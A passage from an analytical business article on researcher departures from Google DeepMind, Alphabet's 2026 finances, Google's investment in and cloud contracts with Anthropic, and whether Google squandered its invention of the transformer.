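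Google's competitive position can also affect departures. DeepMind's staff told Nolan that frustration with Google's place in the race was one reason people were leaving. According to Mills, Axios had reported in July that poor morale was partly to blame for the delay to the next Gemini. If both reports are right, the delays drove people out and low morale lengthened the delays, and the dates alone can't show how much each contributed. Zeki's ratio of arrivals to departures at DeepMind doesn't settle the question either, because it fell from 2023 to 2026, a period in which Google's models caught up and then fell behind again.

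### What stayed at Google

Dean led development of the tensor processing unit (TPU), Google's AI chip. He can't take the chips with him, and most of the engineers who design them still work for Google. The company uses TPUs to train Gemini, rents them to other developers, and now also supplies them for customers' own data centres, according to NetEase's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

Alphabet's capital spending, most of it on data centres and their equipment, reached a record $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $24 billion a year earlier. The company expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, Gerut reported. Epoch AI estimates that a star researcher earns $30 million a year. At the third quarter's pace, Alphabet's capital spending exceeds that amount in less than an hour and a half. Google can afford such salaries, but it has more trouble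 competing with younger companies whose shares might multiply in value.

Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the quarter, but its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was minus $9.1 billion. It had also been negative the quarter before, for the first time since the company went public. In June Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, $10 billion of them to Berkshire Hathaway. Five months later Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing. Google's wealth used to set it apart from the labs that hired its researchers, but that advantage has narrowed a great deal.

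Google's products are harder to copy. Search brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter, 12% more than a year earlier, and Pichai said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that the Gemini app passed one billion monthly users, a gain of 350 million in a year. Outside developers' use of Google's models rose by 40% in three months. The app gained those users even though Google spent many months of the year behind its competitors and released no new large model in the third quarter until the final day. Google can offer a decent model to everyone who uses Android or Search, so it doesn't need the best one to find users.

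Google may need a better model to find paying customers. 刘 and 吕 point out that Alphabet's AI revenue comes mainly from renting out computing power, and that the company sells far less access to its own models than OpenAI or Anthropic does. They cite estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that in June Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of $62 billion and OpenAI at $43.5 billion.

DeepMind was also still hiring more researchers than it lost, and Nolan reports that it was gaining expertise in robotics and in machine learning for science. Whether the new researchers are as good as those who left is a matter of opinion for now. Google produced three more models in the seven weeks after Argon, so the remaining staff can at least improve and release models quickly.

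### What Google earns from Anthropic

A quarter of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic. Google is also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and suppliers, so money moves between the two companies in several ways. The amounts below come from Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

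| What for | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in Anthropic | Google | About $33 billion so far, including $10 billion at the November listing |
| Chips and cloud services, April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion, whether or not it uses them |
| More TPU capacity, for delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Anthropic, to Google and other suppliers | An estimated $125 billion to $150 billion |
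| Claude, bought through a Google Cloud account | The customer; Google keeps a fee and passes on the rest | A share of each sale |

At the listing price of $83, Google's 13.4% of Anthropic was worth about $147 billion, or $114 billion more than it had paid. This gain is unrealized, and Google would find it hard to sell so many shares without pushing down the price.

The compute contract brings in ordinary revenue, with a minimum that works out to about $16.5 billion a year, or roughly 13% of Google Cloud's current annual rate of sales. Cloud made an operating profit of 36 cents on each dollar of revenue in the third quarter. Neither company has disclosed how profitable the Anthropic contract is, but if it is about as profitable as the rest of Cloud's business, it would earn Google about $6 billion a year in operating profit.

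Suppose a business pays $100 for Claude through Google Cloud, Google keeps a $5 fee, and Anthropic spends $40 of the rest on Google's chips. Google then makes $5 from the fee and about $14 from the chips. If it would have made $40 by selling the same customer $100 worth of Gemini, it would prefer to win the sale, but it still makes almost half as much when Anthropic wins. These amounts are invented, apart from the profit margin on the chips.

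Google's stake in Anthropic offsets only part of the loss of researchers. When someone who moves from DeepMind adds $1 billion to Anthropic's value, Google's stake gains about $134 million. Google gets nothing comparable from OpenAI or Meta, which together hired more of DeepMind's leavers than Anthropic did. It also can't use its Anthropic shares to stop the hiring, because they carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes this restriction and how the co-founders and an independent trust keep control of the company.

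Google has taken on some risk in return. Its $33 billion would cover more than a quarter of the minimum Anthropic has promised to pay it in cloud bills, so Google is partly financing its own customer. A collapse in demand for Claude would threaten both those payments and the value of Google's stake in Anthropic. Renting chips to Anthropic also leaves fewer for Gemini's researchers, unless Google would not have built those chips otherwise.

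Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud partners could put their own need for chips ahead of Anthropic's, and could use what they learn about its prices and operations to compete with it. Sales through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds made up 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Google can therefore learn something about what Anthropic's customers want and pay without hiring anyone from Anthropic.

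### Meta's hiring and OpenAI's losses

If gaining or losing researchers decided a firm's position, Meta should have risen after 2025 and OpenAI should have sunk after 2024.

Meta's models had fallen well behind when it began to offer enormous pay packages, but within about a year of that hiring campaign it was competitive again. 华尔街见闻 reported that by August 2026 some of its new models had beaten Gemini on several benchmarks. In October, Meta's Muse Wonder scored 1659 on a test of office work by Artificial Analysis, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 1609, though Carbon led the overall index that month. Gemini 4 Neon overtook Muse Wonder on the office-work test in November with 1700.

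The new recruits probably helped, but Meta changed its staff, managers and chip supply at the same time, and its capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1678 on the same test of office work, higher than Muse Wonder, though Moonshot had made no offers on anything like Meta's scale.

OpenAI stayed competitive after most of its founders left. By the end of 2024 only three of the eleven remained, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba. Ilya Sutskever left in May of that year, John Schulman in August and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, in September. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 that month, and two years later it had the second-ranked model on Artificial Analysis's index. It lost the lead to Google for a while in autumn 2025, about 18 months after Sutskever left. That timing is consistent with the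 departures having hurt OpenAI, but it recovered without getting him back. It was also hiring far more people than it lost, so it had plenty of replacements.

OpenAI's most damaging loss was probably an earlier one, the group that left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Their departure didn't stop OpenAI from building GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, but in November 2026 Anthropic's best model ranked above OpenAI's. People who leave may do their old employer great harm by making a rival stronger, even if it can replace most of what it lost.

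Gemini is close to the leading models without the Transformer paper's eight authors, so their departures did no lasting damage to Google's ability to build models. How much they and other former employees helped competitors is harder to measure, because those competitors also learned from Google's papers.

### Did Google waste its invention?

One can easily argue that Google wasted its advantage. It invented the transformer, employed the people who understood it best, owned more chips than almost anyone and had a working chatbot by 2021. Other companies then used the design to build businesses that together earn more than $100 billion a year, and Google has paid $33 billion for a minority stake in one of them.

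Those who take the opposite view point out that Alphabet has hardly suffered. Its revenue has grown from $283 billion in 2022 to an annual rate of more than $500 billion. Google Cloud's sales doubled in the year to September 2026, largely because other companies wanted to run AI on its computers. Some of that demand exists only because Google let everyone use the transformer. Publishing also helped Google recruit when researchers expected to share their work, and Google gained ideas from other labs. OpenAI's o1, for instance, showed that a model could give better answers by working through a problem at length, and Google soon released reasoning models of its own.

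Google might not have gained much by keeping the transformer's design secret. Attention was already a familiar technique in 2017, and other groups were looking for alternatives to recurrent networks, so someone would probably have found a similar design within a few years. Google patented the transformer in 2019 but has apparently never sued anyone for using it. Above all, Google's managers did not want to release a chatbot. If the design had stayed secret and no competitor had pressured them, they might have kept using it to improve Search and Translate.

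Google's decision not to launch a chatbot is therefore much easier to criticize as wasteful than its decision to publish the Transformer paper. Launching in 2021 might have kept Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas at Google, given the company the first large group of chatbot users, and taught its managers what those users wanted. It would also have exposed Google to the scandals its leaders feared, when its models made more mistakes than they do now.

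How much the delay hurt Google depends on what happens to Search. Search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, below the 15% analysts had expected. Gerut reported that investors worry people are taking their questions to chatbots. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found that clicks on Google's ads were also growing more slowly than earlier in the year. But people are searching more, so some of the slowdown may come from Google's own AI answers, which give users less reason to click.
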